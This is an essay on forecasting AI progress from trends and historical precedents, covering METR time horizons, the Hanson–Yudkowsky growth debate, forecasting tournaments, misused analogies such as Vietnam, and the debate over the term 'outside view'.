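| 20 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 42 | 64 | 64 | 39 |
| 70 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |

After 20 months, the series differ by only 6%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, even though their limits differ by a factor of 100. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, since tiny changes in the early points would produce very different limits. It also saw no sign of a slowdown.

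Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they level off once a test becomes too easy, even if models keep improving. METR's time horizon avoids a fixed ceiling only as long as METR keeps adding longer tasks.

A forecaster can do better by identifying a limit and estimating when the trend will reach it. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Because this training began as a small part of the computing budget, companies could expand it much faster than the budget itself. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though the forecast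 could still come true in 2027.

Evidence from inside a company also gives no sign of an approaching limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and saw no clear bottleneck. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

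Progress has sometimes passed a supposed limit and sometimes stalled unexpectedly. Physicists thought that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until a ceramic discovered in 1987 superconducted at over 90 kelvin. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 meters in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### World economic growth

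The broadest trend that people extrapolate is the growth of the world economy, and the forecast depends on how far back the data goes. Someone who looks only at recent decades will expect growth to continue at roughly 3% a year, which doubles the economy about every 23 years. But growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, so the longer record may lead people to expect it to speed up again.

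One way to extrapolate the acceleration is to fit a single curve in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and put the date in their paper's title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and on that day the world had a little over 8 billion people. Grace found a similar pattern in the size of British warships, with a trend that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. It then took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

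The economist Robin Hanson divides the record into separate periods of steady growth, which he calls modes. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he argued that each new mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last. These are approximate doubling times, with the size of the largest animal brains standing in for the economy before there were humans:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
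|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 30 million years | – |
| Hunting | 225,000 years | 130 times |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If another transition sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The hunting and farming economies each grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode began. The industrial economy has now grown by a comparable factor, so Hanson thought a new mode might begin within a century, with intelligent machines as the most likely cause. He considered this weak evidence because it rests on three transitions.

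Hanson also uses his reference class to predict who will benefit from AI. Farming and industry spread as people copied one another and traded, and no single village or firm outgrew the rest of the world, so he expects AI to speed up the whole economy, with many competing developers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson on this in 2008, expects a single AI system to be able to pull far ahead. His main precedent is the evolution of human intelligence. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, with no sign of a fundamentally new design, and humans gained abilities far beyond those of chimpanzees, such as reaching the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he takes this as evidence that modest improvements to a mind can have enormous effects. An AI that does AI research could also improve its own designer, whereas evolution didn't get better at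 designing brains as the brains improved.

Yudkowsky objects that all of Hanson's economic modes ran on human brains of much the same design, so their record can't show what happens when the brains change. He illustrates this with Moore's law. Suppose chips double in speed every two years because human engineers keep improving them. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series would finish within four years. The old trend depended on engineers thinking at a constant speed. However, the calculation assumes that chip design needs only thinking, when it also needs factories and experiments, which would not speed up at the same rate.

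Hanson replies that Yudkowsky's class contains only one case, and that Yudkowsky's theory of how intelligence grows hasn't been tested on others. He also interprets that case differently. For most of the time that humans had large brains, the human population doubled only about every quarter of a million years. He credits the later success to culture, which let people accumulate and share what they learned, so a better brain working alone might not achieve much. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* complains that one section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* addresses a weak version of the opposing argument, since combining many weak outside views is plausibly much better than using a single brittle one.

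The two classes lead to different expectations about the next few years, and each fits part of the recent evidence. AI contributes to AI research at Anthropic, which is the kind of feedback that Yudkowsky's argument depends on, and none of the economic transitions offers a close parallel. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released models within a few months of one another that do well on the ARC puzzles, which is closer to what Hanson would expect. If one company's lead began to widen with each release, that would support Yudkowsky's class.

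## How forecasts built on precedents have scored

Hanson and Yudkowsky can each fit recent events into their preferred class, and it may be years before anyone can say whose forecast was better. But researchers have scored many other forecasts based on past cases, mostly on subjects far from AI, such as railways and labor disputes. Past cases have generally helped more on those subjects than on questions about AI.

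### Railways, roads and chemical plants

Construction provides some of the best data, because planners publish estimates that can be compared with final costs. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of 44 urban rail projects, including London's Tube and the metros of Washington and Mexico City. The projects cost an average of 45% more than forecast after inflation and carried about half the expected passengers. Because the errors are mostly in the same direction, a forecaster who knows their usual size can correct for them.

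Britain's Department for Transport requires anyone seeking project funding to add a percentage, called an uplift, to the estimated cost. Officials calculate the uplift from the overruns of similar completed projects. If the department accepts a 50% risk of an overrun, the uplift is 15% for a road and 40% for a railway. Reducing the risk to 20% raises the uplift for a road to 32%, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million.

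The overruns show that planners' own estimates were poor, but not that the corrected estimates are good. In 2016 the project-management researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference classes directly with the standard methods, using data from real projects, and found that reference classes gave better forecasts of both cost and duration.

The errors also depend on incentives. Railway promoters compete for limited grants, while road builders usually receive a block of money to divide among projects. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, respondents named "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the railways and none of the roads. A promoter who expects a 40% uplift could submit a lower estimate, which would make past overruns a worse guide. The department tries to prevent this by making local authorities pay at least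 half of any later cost increase.

The construction projects closest to AI are 44 chemical plants that used new processes. They cost more than twice their initial estimates, and a year after opening about half produced less than 75% of their intended output. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that companies forecast ordinary plants more accurately because they build them more often. Forty-four plants are enough to form a reference class for new chemical processes, but the data cover cost and early output, and we can learn little from them about how good the technology eventually became.

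### Strikes, takeovers and a dam

When there are too few cases for a base rate, people fall back on analogies. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes one that went wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with the British port of Milford Haven, which it considered the closest match. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

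Green and Armstrong tested whether experts would forecast better if they used analogies more systematically. They wrote disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts picked an outcome. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome it implied. The researchers then used the outcome implied by the case rated most similar as that expert's forecast.

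Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies 46%. The number of analogies made a large difference to accuracy.

| Similar cases the expert could recall | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

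The skeptic and the opponent in the dispute over AI coding tools each cite one precedent, and in this experiment one precedent was barely better than none. Averaging doesn't explain why more cases helped, since four ways of combining all of an expert's analogies were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Perhaps an expert who remembers several cases is more likely to remember a close one. Or people who can recall several cases may understand that kind of conflict better, and would have forecast better anyway.

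In 22 forecasts, experts chose an outcome that their own analogies didn't support. Those choices were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time. Neither experience in conflict management nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy.

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the method did worse than unaided judgment on the nurses' dispute (57% against 73%). The experts also weren't randomly assigned to the two methods. The results support looking for several precedents before making a forecast, but even the best group was wrong 40% of the time.

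### Training people and prompting machines

Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, and it identified the first superforecasters. The tournaments used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened:

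(1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The project gave some forecasters a tutorial, lasting less than an hour, that taught them to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The tutorial also taught people to update their forecasts and review their mistakes, among other things, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

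In 2022 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyze forecasters' written explanations. The best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often, wrote more about the past and put more effort into weighing opposing views. Training moved other people's explanations in the same direction. The link between these habits and accuracy is a correlation, and people who look up base rates are probably careful in other ways too.

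Researchers can isolate the effect of the advice more easily in language models, because they can change one instruction and keep everything else the same. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions about events in late 2024, using 38 prompts. One prompt told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and adjust for the details of the case.

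The prompt about frequencies lowered the models' Brier scores by 0.011, or about 5%, which is close to the low end of the gains from human training. The main analysis couldn't distinguish this gain from chance, but a simpler one found a small, statistically significant improvement. Asking for several reference classes helped even less, and asking for explicit Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior and updating it) made the forecasts clearly worse. The prompt about frequencies supplied no data, so a model had to remember or guess the base rate. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a model that can look up the cases would do.

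### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the scores on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

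The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the actual score was 68%. Both scores fell far in the tails of the forecasts, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Most of the MATH surprise came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%.

Steinhardt then published personal forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) explains that these combined past trends with a list of possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting. The actual MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was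 72.5%, though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%.

These good forecasts came from trends and technical detail, with no comparison to earlier technologies. But two benchmarks in one year are a small sample, and Steinhardt may also have benefited from seeing how far off everyone's forecasts had been the year before. A forecaster can treat past forecasts as a reference class, and if most were too low, that is a reason to make the next one higher.

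### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened with AI.

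| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of its six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, as Scientific American reported in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

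If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But rapid progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, which makes the experts' advantage less certain.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. A general bias for or against new technology can't explain errors in both directions. Someone who put AI and carbon capture in one class of promising technologies and gave both the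 same middling forecast would also have been wrong about both.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still didn't clearly beat continuing the current trend.

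The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily support expecting little from AI. On MATH, the rule would have predicted that the 2022 record would stand, which was one of the worst forecasts available. A forecaster has to decide beforehand whether the rule suits questions about AI progress.

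### What the forecasters were reasoning from

The written reasons suggest that the forecasters relied more on trends and other people's opinions than on classes of past technologies. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarizes what the teams wrote about when advanced AI would arrive. Those who expected it sooner cited recent progress, the "scaling laws" by which larger models perform predictably better, and AI's record of beating forecasts. One forecaster quoted Steinhardt's 12.7% and 50.3% as a warning not to underestimate progress. Those who expected it later replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and that scaling laws might fail.

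Much of the disagreement was therefore about which stretch of the record to extend. This choice mattered for forecasts of spending on the largest training run. Teams with low forecasts argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that faster growth couldn't last, so they expected less than $40 million in 2024. Less than five months after the tournament closed, OpenAI released GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million to train. Experts' initial forecasts for 2030 were much higher than superforecasters', but they lowered them after the discussion, so the better-informed group seems to have been persuaded in the wrong direction.

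We can't tell from these documents how well each kind of reasoning scored, because the teams summarized all their members' arguments together and didn't link them to individual forecasts. In the tournament, people who argued mostly from trends underestimated AI, but nobody put the same questions to a group that had to start from precedents.

The organizers also hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, and the record so far gives little reason to trust one group's dates over the other's.

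Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole field, which has no resolved forecasts of AGI to learn from. They note that AI researchers' median forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart. A forecast that moves this much in a year probably did not rest on a stable base rate.

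### Forecasting the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey whose results were published in February 2026, it asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

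Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which separates two kinds of question. Looking up data and establishing base rates helps answer dataset questions, such as whether a published economic figure will rise, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. One AI system now ranked above the superforecasters on these too.

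The panel's question was about beating the superforecasters, so parity falls just short. Still, all three median dates look late. The linear extrapolation in *ai is not normal technology* gave mid-2027, which was closer but also late. The superforecasters came closer than the experts this time, which is another reason not to assume that either group is generally better at forecasting AI.

Some superforecasters had argued that the milestone wouldn't mean much because the human baseline comes from 2024, many questions concern weather, sports and finance, and so many AI entries compete that one might pass the mark by luck. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a related objection. Forecasters see the current market price with each market question, and by August 2026, none of the 527 who had taken the test, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price by more than luck could explain.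 This suggests that the market questions are a weak test of who has better judgment, because copying the price does about as well as anyone, but it doesn't restore the superforecasters' lead.

### Checking the pundits

Few people who make public arguments about AI enter forecasting tournaments, so someone has to collect their predictions and check them. The programmer Dan Luu has done this for technology optimists and for a skeptic. In 2022 Luu compared predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, with what had happened, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Those who did badly seldom studied their past errors and tended to apply a few big ideas to every subject, much as someone might explain every new technology by a single favorite precedent.

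*How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (Luu, 2026) examines the predictions of the AI skeptic Luu had seen cited most. Luu's detailed example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue had grown 16% in 2023, to $135 billion. At that rate it would have reached about $182 billion in 2025, but it reached $201 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft also grew by at least 14% in both 2024 and 2025.

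Luu also examined Zitron's reasoning. Zitron's case about Meta rested partly on a claim that Facebook was losing users. That claim apparently came from an outside company's estimates, and Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. Even a real fall wouldn't have shown that Meta was about to shrink. A summary on another blog, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, describes Luu's findings as "one wrong prediction after another".

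Luu reports no strong position for or against AI progress, and concedes that someone whose reasonable arguments happened not to work out could have the same record. The check covers one skeptic and doesn't compare Zitron with other commentators who made predictions at the same time. Zitron's predictions also came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The result is a good reason to stop relying on Zitron's forecasts about these companies, but it doesn't refute other skeptics, just as Luu's earlier review doesn't refute everyone who expects rapid progress.

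### When precedents have helped

Precedents have been most useful when forecasters had many cases, knew how those cases had turned out, and were dealing with a process that stayed much the same. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give weather forecasting as the clearest example, because meteorologists make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. Roads meet these conditions fairly well, conflicts poorly, and the long-run effect of AI on employment worst of all. The poor fit may be why even the best structured analogies for conflicts failed so often.

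Precedent-based forecasts do better on some questions about AI, particularly when the reference class is earlier AI results. Sarma and colleagues note that models often approach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release. That pattern is a plausible starting point for forecasting progress on a new benchmark such as ARC-AGI-4, and a better one than the history of electricity. It is not yet a proper base rate, because it covers only leading benchmarks and leaves out forgotten ones.

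## How historical comparisons are misused

People who want to win an argument can slant a precedent, sometimes without noticing, much as railway promoters who wanted grants slanted their forecasts. The best-documented example of a slanted precedent concerns a decision about war.

### Choosing the case after the conclusion

On July 21, 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send another 100,000 American troops to South Vietnam. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record the precedents they cited. George Ball, an undersecretary of state who opposed the plan, asked whether the Vietnamese communists would avoid open battle, as they had against the French, whom they defeated at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He also showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public support during the Korean War. Henry Cabot Lodge, who supported the plan, saw a similarity to "our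 indolence at Munich", where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. When Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, one of the two Bundy brothers present said it would not, because Korea had a status quo to return to.

Each adviser's precedent supported the policy he favored. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues that leaders use analogies to justify policies and also to decide what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and which response is likely to work. If Khong is right, Lodge may have wanted troops because he feared another Munich. A listener usually can't tell whether an adviser drew his conclusion from the precedent or chose the precedent to support it.

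We can more easily observe how people treat precedents they dislike. Three weeks before the meeting, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, examined the French case in a memo, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), and concluded that the similarities were superficial. He argued that France had been a colonial power trying to restore its rule, while the United States was answering a request for help. France and its local allies had 470,000 men in the war, compared with 320,000 Americans and South Vietnamese. The French public had turned against its war, but 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of theirs.

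Some of the differences Bundy saw between France and the United States in Vietnam arose only because he compared France at the end of a seven-year war with the United States near the start of one. The New York Review of Books makes this point in a review of *Thinking in Time*, by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. Bundy might have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, before it had committed so many men, and asked whether the United States in 1968 could come to resemble France in 1954. By 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam, and Johnson, facing a revolt in his own party, did not run for reelection.

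People on both sides of the AI debate can make Bundy's mistake. A skeptic who says AI is unlike the internet because few firms have reorganized around it is comparing AI four years after ChatGPT with the internet after several decades. An enthusiast who dismisses web page builders as a backwater is judging them as they are today, not as they were in 1996, when Microsoft bought FrontPage's maker. We can check such a claim by asking whether the difference would remain if we compared both cases at the same age.

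*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes, step by step, a remedy that Neustadt and May proposed. Before using a precedent, decision-makers separate what they know about the present case from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list how the two cases are alike and how they differ. May thought they should discuss the precedent further if they couldn't find at least three of each. They also ask what new evidence would change their minds about a presumption. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a public health professor who asked it before the United States began vaccinating the whole country in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

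Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against the strike. They also dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Donato admits that it would be simplistic to credit this careful use of history with ending the crisis.

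Bundy's memo was itself largely a list of differences, so making a list doesn't prevent advocacy. The exercise is more useful when people have to do it for the precedent they like. In the dispute over AI coding tools, the lists might look like this:

| | Skeptic's precedent: web page builders | Opponent's precedent: the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Likenesses | People get working results without writing code | Most industries can use it |
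| | Promoters promised less need for professionals | Specialists used it first |
| | Professionals often had to repair the results | The number of users grew quickly |
| Differences | Page builders made only web pages | The internet mainly connects people, while AI does work that people are paid to do |
| | They did not test and correct their own work | Each new user made the internet more useful to the others |
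| | They needed a person to design the page | Many early users had to buy a computer first |

The skeptic has to admit that page builders couldn't test their own work, a limitation the opponent would have pointed out anyway, and the opponent has to admit that the internet's growth is weak evidence about programmers' jobs.

People can also take more from a precedent than it supports. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the democracies had failed to stop Hitler, Mussolini and Japan. As Neustadt and May point out, that precedent supported driving the invaders back. Truman went further and invaded the North, and China entered the war. Similarly, the electricity precedent may support a large eventual effect from AI without supporting any particular date for it.

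### Remembering only one kind of error

People who expect AI to change the world often answer skeptics by saying that experts doubted the internet too. They usually cite an essay that the astronomer Clifford Stoll published in Newsweek in February 1995. Stoll wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and scoffed at a prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) describes how readers keep rediscovering the essay and mocking it. Stoll had been online for two decades, and his headline claimed only that cyberspace would never be nirvana, but according to TheWrap he argued that the internet "was never going to catch on".

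Some of Stoll's doubts proved right. In passages reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Internet?*, he compared online discussion to citizens band radio, with its harassment and anonymous threats, and warned that when almost everyone shouts, few listen. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* quotes his complaint that without editors the internet had become a "wasteland of unfiltered data". The Rumpus' *The Web Isn’t Nirvana* (2015) found some of his predictions surprisingly accurate and others laughable. It also counted as a mistake his claim that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, though schools still employ teachers.

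Collections of doubts that proved wrong can also leave out the technologies that failed. In his 2023 essay *Why AI will save the world*, Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm a16z wrote that every new technology "that matters" has caused a moral panic, and cited an archive of such panics. The words "that matters" limit the sample to technologies that succeeded. To learn anything from the doubts, we also need to know how often people doubted the technologies that failed.

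Suppose that 20 of 100 promising technologies turn out to be transformative, and that people mocked 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. Then 18 of the 90 mocked technologies succeeded. That is 20%, the same rate as for the whole group, so mockery was no evidence either way. If people had instead mocked 60% of the successes and 95% of the failures, 12 of the 88 mocked technologies would have succeeded, or about 14%, and mockery would be a mild reason for doubt. Even if Andreessen has all the facts about past panics right, we can't tell from them which of these situations we are in.

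Andreessen also grants that many new technologies led to bad outcomes, and that often these technologies did a great deal of good too. The essay's argument is therefore more careful than the slogan people take from it.

Skeptics make the opposite selection when they list failed hype and omit the promises that came true, as the lists of programming tools omitted compilers and spreadsheets. Promoters also exaggerated the prospects of internet companies before the crash of 2000, but the internet kept spreading. We should be suspicious of any list in which every example ends the same way. Asking the enthusiast or skeptic who made it for an example that ended differently often helps.

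### Treating an open case as closed

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it didn't have any. For years, skeptics cited driverless cars as the standard example of AI that works in demonstrations but is never deployed.

Arguments that cite driverless cars as a failed technology are now out of date, though it is too early to call the cars a finished success. Fortune reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis. But on November 11 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide for the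 second time that year.

Skeptics also cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. American employers still want radiologists. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists treating US Medicare patients in 2023, and training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

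Musk and Hinton both made dated forecasts that we can now score. Musk's million taxis didn't arrive in 2020, and hospitals needed more radiologists in 2021, not fewer. Those forecasts were wrong whatever happens next. Luu could score Zitron's remarks about Meta in the same way once the company had published its revenue. We still don't know whether driverless cars will replace most drivers, or AI most radiologists, and the staffing figures above predate the models of 2026. Musk's and Hinton's forecasts therefore belong in a reference class of dated forecasts about AI, where both count as too early. That class should also include forecasts that were too late, such as the superforecasters' one about the Mathematical Olympiad.

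Medical researchers have a standard way to handle unfinished cases, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. They count each patient only for as long as they have followed that patient. Suppose we want to know how often a promised technology succeeds within 20 years, and we have five cases:

| Technology | Years since the first serious attempt | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Still open |
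| B | 10 | Succeeded in year 10 |
| C | 15 | Still open |
| D | 20 | Succeeded in year 20 |
| E | 25 | Still open |

If we call every open case a failure, the success rate is 40%. If we leave the open cases out, it is 100%. The medical method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, looks at each success in turn. Four of the technologies had reached year 10, and one of them succeeded then, so three quarters were still waiting. Two had reached year 20, and one succeeded, so half of those were still waiting. The share without success after 20 years is

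3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8

which gives a 62.5% chance of success within 20 years. The method assumes that the open cases have the same prospects as others of the same age, and five cases are far too few for a precise answer. But it shows how much a forecast can depend on what we do with unfinished cases. When someone says that a technology "never happened", we should ask what date the promise named and when the speaker last looked.

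### Calling a hunch a statistic

The outside view's reputation comes from experiments in which people forecast events much like ones they had been through before. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one about Christmas shopping. People who made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar case, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had finished earlier work one day before the deadline too, so asking themselves when they finished last time would have given them an almost perfect forecast.

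Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argues that people have borrowed this reputation for many other kinds of reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, compiled a list of things that people had called the outside view in hundreds of conversations about AI. These are the main entries:

| What people were doing | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Taking a probability from how often similar events happened |
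| Trend extrapolation | Forecasting AI from the growth of the world economy |
| Averaging several methods | Giving a persuasive model only half the weight |
| Correcting for bias | Doubling an estimate because things usually take longer than people expect |
| Deferring to many people | Adopting the view of markets or expert surveys |
| Distrusting strange ideas | Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction |
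| Stating a prior | Calling an event unlikely on the basis of intuition |

Kokotajlo listed things that people called the outside view, and only the first entry uses a base rate. He also listed things that people called the inside view, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines appeared on both lists. When someone said that an event was unlikely "on the outside view", Kokotajlo would ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a data set, such as Davidson's four reference classes for AGI, and sometimes they just found the idea weird. Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of the term involved reference classes.

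Kokotajlo thinks every method on the list of things people call the "outside view" is sometimes appropriate, including distrust of strange ideas, but objects that the label makes a guess seem as reliable as a method researchers have tested. In Kokotajlo's example of bias correction, someone adjusts an estimate by intuition and ignores biases in the other direction, whereas the original method corrects for bias by looking up what happened in similar cases. Kokotajlo therefore wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using.

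Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He predicted that people would call everything "reference class forecasting" instead, still choose a class that gave the answer they wanted, claim to be doing what superforecasters do, and put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. He suggested calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. By this rule, a student's next essay belongs with the last ten, but AI coding tools probably don't belong with the six older programming tools, because none of the six could plan and test its own work. One reply was that analogy and reference class forecasting differ only in degree, since even someone forecasting this year's Christmas shopping has to decide how many past years to count.

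Other readers defended the term. One reviewer found the distinction extremely useful for forecasting and pointed out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer wanted people to consider saying something more specific, and to ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by the stronger one. Another reader thought the methods on the first list are alike in looking for patterns, while those on the second look at mechanisms, and didn't take the label to imply that either was better or more scientific.

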